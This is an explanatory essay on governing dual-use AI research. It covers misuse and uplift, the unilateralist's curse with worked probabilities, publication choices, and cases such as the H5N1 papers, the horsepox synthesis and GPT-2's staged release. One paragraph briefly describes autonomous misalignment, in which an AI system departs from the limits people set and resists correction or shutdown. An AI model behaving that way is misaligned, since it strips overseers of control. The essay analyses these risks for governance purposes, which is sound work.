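# Governing dual-use AI research: how governments, researchers and companies work together

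## What dual-use AI research is and who can act on it

Dual-use AI research is artificial intelligence research whose results can be used for both good and harm. These results can be papers, datasets, software or trained models. Hospitals, engineers and security teams use them, but criminals, terrorists and hostile states can too. Governing this research means deciding what to publish or release, to whom, and after which checks. People in AI companies, universities, government ministries, funding bodies, scientific journals and suppliers of laboratory materials make these decisions.

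### Dual use and research of concern

"Dual use" has a narrow and a broad sense. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the phrase to the US Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it in a similar sense, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Other writers apply it to anything with a good main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its makers did not intend, such as hacking, covert political propaganda or war. Discussions of AI mostly need the broad sense, since many of the people who might use a model to cause harm have no connection to an army.

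In the broad sense, almost all AI is dual-use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) compares AI with human intelligence, because a general ability to do tasks that need intelligence can serve both benign and harmful ends. It gives the example of a delivery drone, which may differ very little from a drone that can carry explosives to an address.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and outside colleagues showed, using only computers, that software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. Beneficial and harmful uses overlap even more closely in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, describes a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research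 agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Defenders and intruders do the same work to find a flaw, and differ only in whether they then repair it or use it to break in. A developer who makes a model refuse every question about hacking therefore also takes a tool away from the people who protect networks.

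A category that covers nearly everything is of little use to a regulator. Biologists faced this problem earlier and defined a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The US government's 2012 definition, which appears in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), covers research that can reasonably be expected to produce results that someone could directly misapply, with broad and serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy then narrowed this to fifteen named agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The lead scientist had to identify possible cases. The institution then weighed the benefits against the risks and, where necessary, drew up a plan to reduce the risks.

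A list of that kind may not work outside biology. In a report that draws on French practice, Letourneur, Binder and Dupont extend "research of concern" to other fields, including facial recognition, which can control access to a secure laboratory but can also support abusive surveillance. They argue that nobody can permanently fix the boundaries of the category, because technology and politics keep changing them. They also reject the idea that, because everything is dual-use, one may as well do nothing or ban it all. They prefer to judge each project in its context, with lists for the few areas, such as dangerous pathogens, where experts can draw them up.

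### Misuse, accident and uplift

Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of a model or a research result by a person or group. Definitions in the literature differ on whose intentions count. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as use that the technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Brundage and colleagues look at the user's purpose and include any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This wider definition is the better guide here because it covers cases where the creators intended the harmful use, such as when a ministry orders a system for tracking dissidents and the creators build it as ordered.

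An accident involves no such purpose, as when a self-driving car crashes and harms people although nobody wanted it to. A model that acts against its instructions is a different case again, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from misuse. In misuse, the user supplies the harmful aim and the system may do just what the user asks, whereas in autonomous misalignment the system's own behaviour departs from the aims or limits that people set for it. Writers disagree on how to classify such cases. Boulanin and colleagues place loss of human control under accidents, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats it as a separate class of risk, covering systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down.

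The distinction matters because the two dangers need different remedies. Checking customers' identities can keep a model away from a known criminal, but it doesn't stop a model from departing from an honest customer's instructions. Making a model perfectly obedient would make it more useful to a criminal. The two dangers can also occur together, as when someone with a harmful aim releases a system that then goes further than they intended.

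How much AI adds to the danger of misuse is a question of *uplift*: how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the tools that person would otherwise have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the relation in schematic form:

$$C_{\rm user,eff} = f_{\rm amp}(C_{\rm user}, C_{\rm AI}, X)$$

Here $C_{\rm user}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\rm AI}$ is the capability of the system, and $X$ is any outside access the work can use, such as tools or information. The left-hand side is what the person can do with help. Nobody has fitted numbers to this formula, and it allows for cases where the help makes no difference, because the effect depends on the user's skill, the task and the model's reliability. The formula is useful as a reminder that a claim of uplift needs a baseline. A novice with a chatbot should be compared with a novice with a search engine and a textbook.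 The term "marginal risk", from the debate on releasing model weights, is based on the same comparison.

Much of the evidence falls short of this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a model that outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That score measures knowledge, not how much further a beginner with the model would get at a laboratory bench, where getting materials and practical skill are still obstacles. The report also notes that uplift studies are hard to carry out. Actual harm from fraud and cyberattacks is much better documented, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on incident records up to August 2026, rates the evidence there as strong. But counting attacks that involve AI does not measure uplift, because some of the attackers would have managed without AI and part of any rise may come from better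 detection.

### What there is to restrict

Any restriction on dual-use AI research has to apply to something the research produces, and these outputs differ in how long anyone can control them.

A paper is the hardest research output to take back, because anyone can use its ideas once it is published. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other groups reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks. Before publication, researchers can leave out a detail or delay the paper, and a journal can ask for changes or refuse to print it, as the dispute over H5N1 bird-flu experiments showed. Computer security researchers customarily withhold a method of attack until the software's makers have had a chance to fix the flaw.

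Data and code allow finer control. The holder of a dataset can remove its dangerous parts before anyone trains a model on it, or share it only on request. The drug-discovery team proposed similar limits for code. The public would query the model over the internet, and researchers would have to request the code or data. Brundage and colleagues did not expect limits on code to succeed alone, because compliance is never perfect and a well-funded adversary can steal code that isn't public. They thought such limits could still help against less capable attackers when combined with better security and earlier warning.

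Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has them has the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a user can then remove the safeguards and run it where no one else can see. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

Access to a running model is the easiest thing to adjust. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and answers users' requests. It can filter inputs and outputs, close the accounts of known attackers, or reserve a capability for vetted organisations, and it can change these measures quickly. The drawback is that a private company then decides who may study or use the capability. Letourneur and colleagues worry that control of information could concentrate power, and Brundage and colleagues questioned how long a central service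 could hold its position as computing power and expertise spread.

AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, so their access to tools is another thing to restrict. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that agents with access to chemistry, biology or hacking tools can lower the barriers to harmful capabilities. The researchers call for explicit limits on the authority of agents that start physical experiments, records of each action the agents take, and points at which a human must approve the next step.

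Some misuse also requires physical resources. Someone trying to poison a city needs materials, equipment and usually a supplier. A cyberattack needs none of these, so preventing one depends more on restrictions on models and access.

### The 2018 report and its four recommendations

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was arguably the first full statement of the view that governments, researchers and companies must manage the misuse of AI together. Earlier work had covered particular scenarios, such as the subversion of autonomous weapons, but according to the report, nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent as a whole. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, the security company Endgame, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI company OpenAI. Two of the OpenAI contributors, Dario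 Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable general-purpose models.

They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, which would increase the number of attackers and of targets worth attacking. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were better aimed and harder to trace. Their main example was the fraudulent message tailored to one victim, which had required hours of skilled research but which software might soon produce in bulk. Boulanin and colleagues describe a similar, later case. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude in extortion schemes to choose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and write the threats.

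Two of the four recommendations address a cycle that workshop participants had described. Policymakers without deep technical knowledge write poor rules. Researchers fear premature rules and worry that talk of misuse might damage their field's reputation and funding, so they avoid the subject, and policymakers don't gain the knowledge they lack. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate misuse. They added that governments should avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are proportionate.

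They recommended that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they choose to study, and approach the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. Many scientists had no reason to form this habit. Four years later, the drug-discovery team wrote of the possibility of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". They considered it only after an invitation from an arms-control conference.

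The remaining two recommendations are for the AI field as a whole. The first is to borrow methods from areas with longer experience of dual-use problems, above all computer security. The main example is red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. The second is to bring civil society, national security experts, businesses that build AI into their products, ethicists and the general public into the discussion.

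These recommendations cover who should talk to whom, but not who decides when the parties disagree, who pays, or what happens to a company that declines to take part. Brundage and colleagues said they wanted to draw attention to possible measures, many of them untried, rather than press detailed proposals that might prove unworkable. Their list of research questions contains more concrete ideas, including risk assessment before publication, central services that provide a capability without handing over the technology, and the sharing of sensitive results among trusted organisations. They also warned that a company should not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that serves its competitive position, and that anyone who restricts openness should give the reasons in public.

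### Who holds what

The case for cooperation rests on an uneven distribution of knowledge and power.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | The models, records of how customers use them, the power to refuse requests and close accounts | Sight of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines; in small firms, the means to deal with dual-use questions | *International AI Safety Report 2026*; Boulanin and colleagues |
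| Academic researchers | Expert knowledge and the earliest view of what a result makes possible | Training in dual-use questions and time to think about them | Letourneur and colleagues; National Academies |
| Governments | Legal force, public money, intelligence services and, in some countries, institutes that test models | Deep technical understanding; freedom from the wish to see their own industries win | Brundage and colleagues; Letourneur and colleagues |
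| Funders and journals | The power to refuse money or publication | Reach over private research and over papers that authors post online before review | National Academies |
| Suppliers, such as DNA and chemical synthesis firms | The order itself: what the customer wants and who the customer is | Certainty about the customer's purpose; in chemistry, as of 2022, firm rules on what to check | King's College London |
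| Infrastructure operators, such as power companies and hospitals | The systems that attackers aim at, and the ability to repair them | Standard ways to judge whether an AI security tool is reliable enough to install | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Civil society, including the press | Independence and the ability to raise an alarm | Access to unreleased models; enough material in languages other than English | Boulanin and colleagues; Letourneur and colleagues |

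Members of each group in the table differ widely. Small and medium-sized companies commonly told Boulanin and colleagues that they seldom prioritized dual-use questions and that the big AI firms were much better placed to deal with such questions. Some journals have professional editors and advisers who know the subject, while many others depend on volunteer academics who may know little about it. Journalists can expose a reckless experiment, but their reporting can also show malicious readers where to look.

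The parties also act at different times. At the National Academies workshop, the bioethicist Alta Charo described opportunities for oversight at each stage of research, from planning and funding through the experiments to publication and product development. A funder can steer a project before it starts, while a journal receives it only at the end. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization argued at the workshop that a dual-use problem first noticed in a submitted manuscript is a sign of earlier failures. A company that trains a model with its own money and publishes no paper does not have to go through a funder or a journal. One workshop participant worried about a similar gap in private research, and others replied that many companies had taken voluntary measures.

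## Why one group acting alone cannot manage the risk

These groups cannot manage the risk by each looking after only its own part, with a company deciding on its own releases, an intelligence agency pursuing the people it already suspects, and a journal judging the papers that reach it. There are four reasons. Well-meaning groups that decide separately release too much. Developers do not bear most of the harm they might cause. The facts that would expose an attack are split between organisations. An attacker can go to whichever supplier checks least.

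### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories have each built the same tool, and any of them can release it without the others' consent. Each wants to release it only if it would do more good than harm. None of them knows whether it would, so each estimates the tool's net benefit, some too high and others too low. The tool comes out as soon as the most optimistic laboratory approves, even if all the others object. The highest estimate in a group is usually too high, and the error grows with the size of the group.

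Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They took the idea from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The problem can arise even when nobody is greedy or careless.

An example with numbers shows how large the effect can be. Five laboratories consider a release whose true value is −1, meaning that it would do net harm. Each laboratory's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A laboratory releases if its estimate is above 0, so it makes the mistake only when it overrates the release by more than one standard deviation. The probability of that, $p$, is 0.16. If $N$ laboratories decide separately, the chance that at least one of them releases is

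$$P = 1-(1-p)^N = 1-0.84^5 \approx 0.58$$

The result depends heavily on who gets to decide:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release (value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good release (value +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five may veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |

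Averaging does slightly better than voting because a vote throws away how strongly each laboratory feels.

In the veto row, where any one laboratory may block a release, good work with a true value of +1 is blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support. Requiring everyone's approval therefore skews decisions as much as letting anyone release, but in the opposite direction. The curse is a reason to pool judgements, but not to be cautious for its own sake.

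*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) describes a real case from biology. In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by post. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but the same method would work for its relative, the smallpox virus, which was eradicated decades ago. US review rules did not apply, because horsepox was not on the list of dangerous agents and a private company, Tonix, had paid for the work. Two leading journals rejected the paper. A third, *PLOS One*, published it after a committee reviewed the security risk and found that the benefits were greater. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that the unilateralist's curse was at work. It does show that one journal can publish a paper that others have refused.

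### How far the numbers hold

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that errors are independent. Developers read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire from the same places. If the five laboratories' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release falls from 58% to 41%, because the laboratories tend to be right or wrong together. But correlation makes pooling much less reliable. A majority vote is wrong 11% of the time instead of 3%, and averaging is wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%.

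AI itself may make this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that people who consult the same few language models have only a few independent opinions between them, however many people there are. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong on about 1.5% of questions. The data are synthetic, so these figures do not measure real models, but a company and its regulator who both ask the same chatbot about a release have not obtained two independent opinions.

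Estimates may also be biased in the same direction. If every laboratory overrates the release by one point, the estimates centre on 0 instead of −1, and both voting and averaging are as likely to approve the release as to reject it. A developer who expects to profit from a release has a motive to overrate it, and a panel of only developers would share that motive. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, which is a good reason to include people from outside the industry.

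A laboratory that knows about the curse can do a good deal to correct for it without talking to anyone, but conferring with other laboratories helps far more. On its own, it can reason that its decision matters only if every other laboratory has held back, which is evidence that the release is a bad idea. In the five-laboratory example, raising the bar for release from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful release from 58% to about 11%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which researchers each have a hunch, right 75% of the time, about whether publishing a paper would be good. If 15 researchers simply follow their hunches, somebody publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they reason as above, each publishes on only about 15% of favourable hunches, and the figure drops to about 43% by the post's formulas. A majority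 vote would bring it to about 2%.

Conferring takes time and trust. Groups that make the same discovery may not know about each other, and a laboratory can't ask ten rivals whether to publish a dangerous method without revealing that the method exists. Even researchers who worry about AI's harms often work apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and classified 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. They used a language model to sort the papers, and researchers writing narrow technical papers have little reason to discuss a neighbouring field, so the figure is better evidence that the two fields work separately than that they are hostile to each other.

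Existing institutions already do some of the pooling. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist can safely pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups.

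### Costs that fall on outsiders

Good judgement would not be enough, because a company can know that a release is risky and still have reasons to go ahead. As Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, safety work takes money and time. In most industries a company recovers some of this, because customers pay more for safe products and safety work helps it avoid injury damages and regulatory penalties.

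These incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the likely victims aren't customers at all. For example, someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice usually didn't buy the cloning software. And a large enough disaster would cause more damage than everything the company owns is worth, so the company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

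Competition makes the shortfall larger. If the first company to finish earns the most, a developer can get ahead by cutting testing, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in the same order as before but with riskier systems, a result they all like less than where they started. A company that refuses to cut testing loses ground without making its rivals' systems any safer.

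The weakest premise is that companies profit from being first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, acknowledge that later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and they describe their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Employees also care about things other than profit. The argument gives a reason to expect companies to cut corners but doesn't show how much they do. Drug companies race too, but regulators and courts have raised the minimum standard they must all meet. Without such a standard, Askell and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more readily when they trust each other and when a company loses little by keeping an agreement that another breaks.

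### What companies and intelligence agencies each know

A developer can see what people type into its model, but it often doesn't know who they are or what else they are doing. An intelligence agency may know that a group is looking for a pathogen, and even which front company buys for it, without seeing the group's conversations with a chatbot. A question about growing bacteria looks like homework to the developer, and a purchase of laboratory equipment may look like ordinary business to the agency, so only someone who knew about both would be alarmed.

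In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that this split is a bigger problem in biology than in computer security. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and governments have built channels for sharing at least unclassified information about them. Known attempts to misuse AI in biology are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and no comparable channel exists. She blames the improvised dispute of June 2026 on the lack of shared facts and settled procedures. In that dispute, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a weakness that the company considered narrow.

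Better information might not have settled that dispute, since the two sides also had different interests. Sharing information has risks too. An agency that passes on intelligence may expose its source, and a company that hands over its users' conversations gives the state a new means of surveillance. Someone therefore needs to be able to combine the two kinds of knowledge in specific cases, but this doesn't require giving everyone all the information.

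### Protection as strong as the least careful actor

When several suppliers offer the same thing, an attacker refused by one can try the next, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful supplier the attacker can find. The only known samples of horsepox were at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would not let Evans's team use them commercially. The team made the virus from mail-order DNA instead. It was a legitimate research group, but someone with worse intentions could look for the same workaround. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) concluded from the episode that screening of DNA orders did not cover the majority of firms.

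If nine out of ten suppliers check their customers, an attacker who tries one supplier at random and gives up after a refusal succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds. The nine suppliers' checks are much more useful if they tell each other and the police about suspicious orders, because a persistent attacker may then leave up to nine warnings before reaching the tenth supplier.

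One group's restraint can still help when other suppliers are careless, because they may offer something worse or offer it later. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, for example, so a careful leading developer can give defenders more time. Many attackers are also impatient or unskilled. But the argument that others will supply what one group withholds is stronger for countries. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move to escape national rules, and Bostrom and colleagues observe that if each country follows only its own law, the country most in favour of a risky project is the most likely to allow it.

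### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

All these arguments assume that a release can do harm. But publishing a dangerous result also helps people defend against it, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding that it helps attackers more is only one consideration against publishing.

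How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who were already close to discovering it, while finished code helps people with less skill.

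Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something new that they can act on. Acting on it requires a fix that reaches everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Software usually does well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. So security researchers' custom of waiting for a patch before publishing often makes sense.

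In biology, publishing research often helps attackers more than defenders. Research that makes a virus easier to produce helps an attacker straight away, whereas defenders may need a vaccine, and scientists have long failed to develop one for some viruses, such as HIV. Publication looks better where an effective treatment could follow reasonably soon. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

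Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively suggest that disclosing much AI research is riskier than disclosing software flaws. Many misuses exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that nobody can change overnight. Detection software may help, but the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained it on many new examples. This argument applies best to deception. For AI that finds flaws in software, the case for disclosure to those who can repair them remains strong, provided they can do so quickly enough.

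Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that someone else would soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this justification and recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory thinks its own restraint is pointless, none will hold back.

### Cartels, capture and concentrated power

Groups that learn to cooperate can also do so for bad ends. The working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the example of mafia bosses who form a cartel. Any boss can break it up by leaving, and everyone else is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Similarly, companies would each prefer to avoid price wars, and customers gain because they can't.

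Askell and colleagues reply that companies can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete over everything else. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because an agreement to hold back a model until it passes certain tests also limits what customers can buy, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. One sensible check is whether the people who bear the risk would support the agreement if they saw the evidence for it, so someone outside the industry needs to see that evidence.

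Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a serious worry in AI. Regulators depend on developers for technical facts, and a large developer can favour rules that it can easily afford to follow but that would ruin a small rival. Armstrong says that where capture has spoiled regulation, companies must take responsibility themselves, but this offers little protection if the same companies captured the regulator. Independent researchers and journalists are a better safeguard, but they need access. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research is one way outsiders can see what laboratories are doing, so restrictions that keep results from attackers may also prevent independent scrutiny.

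A further objection, raised in the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that much progress came from people who defied the majority, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of the colleagues who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess defiance was useful. Nobody has counted the successes and failures to settle this. Defiance is also less dangerous when others can correct a mistake afterwards, as they can with a bad theory but not with a published recipe for smallpox.

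In Ellsberg's case, they suggest that the people affected should have a say, as well as those able to act. The American public might have voted for the leak. For AI, this would make a panel of leading developers too narrow, since it would leave out everyone who never built the technology because they thought it a bad idea. Giving all the power to one government office would not solve the problem either. In the worked example, an office that relies on its own estimate makes the wrong decision 16% of the time, as often as a single laboratory, and it improves on that only by drawing on other people's judgement.

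## Deciding what research to publish

The decision to publish is often the last chance to stop a risky result from spreading. Biologists have the longest experience of making this decision with governments. AI researchers have borrowed some of their methods, but have fewer funders, editors and rules to rely on.

### From the laboratory to the journal

Researchers are usually the first who can notice that a result is risky. From 2015, American rules required institutions to assess the projects that their lead scientists flagged. Funders can ask about misuse earlier, when researchers apply for grants. According to the National Academies, by 2018 the three largest British funders of life sciences research jointly required applicants to consider misuse, and the European Union could ask a security committee to examine a sensitive application.

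Journals are the last check on dual-use research. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that manuscripts should be checked for dual-use problems, but an editor who finds one may not know whom to ask for advice. One participant at the National Academies' 2018 workshop wanted a clearinghouse that could advise anyone with such a manuscript. Authors can also post a paper online before review. AI researchers do this routinely, often with their code, so in practice they and their employers decide what to publish. By the time a conference reviewer objects, months later, thousands of people may have already read the paper.

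Whoever assesses the result has five choices, and can combine some of them:

| Choice | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Others can check the work and build defences | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Those at risk get time to repair the weakness | Nobody uses the time, or a rival publishes first |
| Leave out details | Readers learn of the danger without getting a recipe | Others can't check the result, and skilled readers may fill the gap |
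| Share details with vetted readers | Selected researchers can check and extend the work | Someone has to vet readers for as long as the details stay dangerous |
| Do not publish | Attackers who couldn't find the result themselves don't get it | Defenders don't get it either |

In April 2025, about 250 people discussed these choices for computational biology at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Many wanted to sort research into tiers, so that most of it stays open and only the riskiest gets a closer look. They also stressed that release is immediate, worldwide and permanent, so assessment should start long before anyone submits a paper. Most participants suggested that an authoritative working group should draw up the framework, including the thresholds between tiers,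 which the field evidently had not yet agreed on.

### Asilomar in 1975

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists with some lawyers, journalists and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and they advised against a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, turned this approach into guidelines for the scientists it supported.

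The scientists saw the problem early because they understood the work, and the government could use its funding to enforce the rules. But conditions were unusually favourable because the field was small, its leaders knew each other, and much of the research depended on public grants. Everyone also feared the same thing, an accident. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is a weak guide to dealing with deliberate attackers. The participants restricted experiments but not publication. Critics have complained ever since that scientists decided largely among themselves about a risk that the public would bear.

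Openness remained the norm for research results. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether to restrict access to the genomes of dangerous microbes, including those a terrorist might use, and recommended no restriction. Russo reports in *NRC wants genome data unfettered* that the committee's chair, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, thought science would gain much more from free exchange than from registering or restricting users.

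### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on H5N1 bird flu. Each team had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had funded both projects. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

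Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see the mutations, since they could then look for them in wild viruses, but no system existed for giving the details to those officials and withholding them from everyone else. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the board read revised manuscripts, which made clearer, among other things, that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died of the infection. The board then reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

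The board changed its mind partly because it had new information, as a review should allow. The lack of a channel for sharing the missing details, however, was a failure of preparation. The government also intervened too late. As the funder, it could have set conditions before the experiments began, but by December Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and reviewers had copies of the papers. Officials seem to have learned from this. In the same week as the board's second meeting, a new US policy told funding agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among their current and proposed projects. Flu researchers had suspended such experiments in January 2012, a pause that ended up lasting a year.

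### American oversight since May 2025

In May 2024, the US government replaced its 2012 and 2015 rules with a broader policy. On 5 May 2025, President Trump rescinded the new policy by executive order and gave officials 120 days to write another. They took more than fourteen months to produce the replacement, which is dated 20 July 2026 and was announced by the NIH on 28 July.

The new federal policy concentrates on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a biological agent harmful new properties, such as spreading more easily or evading a vaccine. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the old approach relied mainly on lists of named agents. The new one can apply to any agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of the specified outcomes and the consequences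 for society could be serious. Federal money cannot fund such research. Borderline projects may still qualify, but only after reviews by the institution, the government and an independent body. Institutions must check all their life sciences research, and a breach can make them ineligible for funding for up to five years.

The independent body addresses an old conflict of interest, in which agencies review projects they fund. The policy's wording is more controversial. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects that the government paused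 in 2025 are still on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Agencies have until November 2026 to issue guidance, which might resolve some of these complaints.

The policy hardly covers AI models. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports that it applies to computational research that results in a dangerous biological agent or involves an organisation the government lists as a concern. Other purely computational work is excluded, although the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. A university team could therefore use federal money to train a protein-design model and publish it without this review. If someone later used the model to make a dangerous virus in a federally funded laboratory, the policy would apply to that second project, but by then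 anyone might have a copy of the model. The policy has even less reach over companies that take no federal research money. The government wants a law to cover privately funded research, which Congress would have to pass.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

With no such review to go through, AI developers have mostly made these decisions themselves. The first prominent case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper and the smallest version, which had about 124 million parameters, but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, as well as the training data and code.

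OpenAI planned to release larger versions step by step while watching how people used the smaller ones, and called the plan an experiment. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

Meanwhile OpenAI gave the larger versions to researchers at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. By November the company had seen no strong evidence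 of misuse, which is somewhat reassuring, although a careful propagandist would not have disclosed the source of the text.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five other groups that had reproduced GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would release his own version but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. But that same month, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, because one team that disagreed was enough to end the restriction, even though discussion had persuaded Leahy to hold back.

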